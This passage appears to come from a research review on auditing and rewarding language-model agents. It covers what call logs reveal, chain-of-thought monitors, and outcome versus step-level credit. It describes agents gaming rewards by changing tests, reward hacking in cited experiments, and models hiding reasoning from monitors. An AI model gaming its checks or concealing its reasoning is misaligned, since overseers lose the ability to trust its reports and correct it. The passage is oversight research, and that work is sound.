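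The records are less informative about what happened between calls, because the harness's state and the outside world stay hidden.

| Question | What the call records contain | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the model have? | The complete prompt | None |
| What did the model ask a tool to do? | The request in its response | None |
| What did the tool do? | Only what a later prompt includes | File changes, command logs and network logs |
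| Why did the run stop? | Often only the last response | The harness's code, settings and logs |
| Why did the episode earn its reward? | The reward itself | The grader's code and test output |

For example, a response might run a script that prints "done". The call record contains the command and perhaps its output, but the script could have repaired the function, changed the tests or downloaded a file. A snapshot of the disk and a network log would show what it did.

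Auditors should ask for the original call log as well as the training samples, because the samples may leave out attempts that the harness rejected and retried. The log also keeps reasoning that a chat template deletes from later prompts. Interrupted runs can be useful too. Polar recovers the calls captured before a timeout and marks the episode as timed out.

These call records are much more useful when they include the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read only actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. But a call record can include only the reasoning that the model writes out. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If so, even a complete log of its calls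 would reveal less about why it acted.

### Outcome credit or supervised steps

The case for outcome-only credit is that no judge scores the policy's steps and the reward doesn't directly score its reasoning. Developers can then monitor that reasoning to find shortcuts and repair the environment. The Gemini comparison supports leaving the reasoning out of the reward, and the gains described earlier show that outcome credit can train capable agents. Step scores can also introduce shortcuts, as when Self-Credit's model learned to search excessively without answering.

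Supervising individual steps is more attractive when an early call can affect how the grader scores later ones. MONA provides direct evidence for this, though in environments designed to contain such a shortcut. TRACE and ProCAP raised task scores, but their tests did not measure whether step-level credit made shortcuts less common. Reward hacking also occurred in Polar, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether step-level credit would reduce it.

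A developer can combine the two approaches by having an overseer score tool calls without reading the reasoning, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the reward. For repository repairs with tests that the agent can't access, outcome credit in a locked-down environment is probably the better starting point. If the agent writes some of its own tests, the developer could limit the calls that write them to one-step credit and give the other calls credit for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues' two-step coding experiment supports using one-step credit for the test-writing calls, but they did not test the mixture on long tasks.
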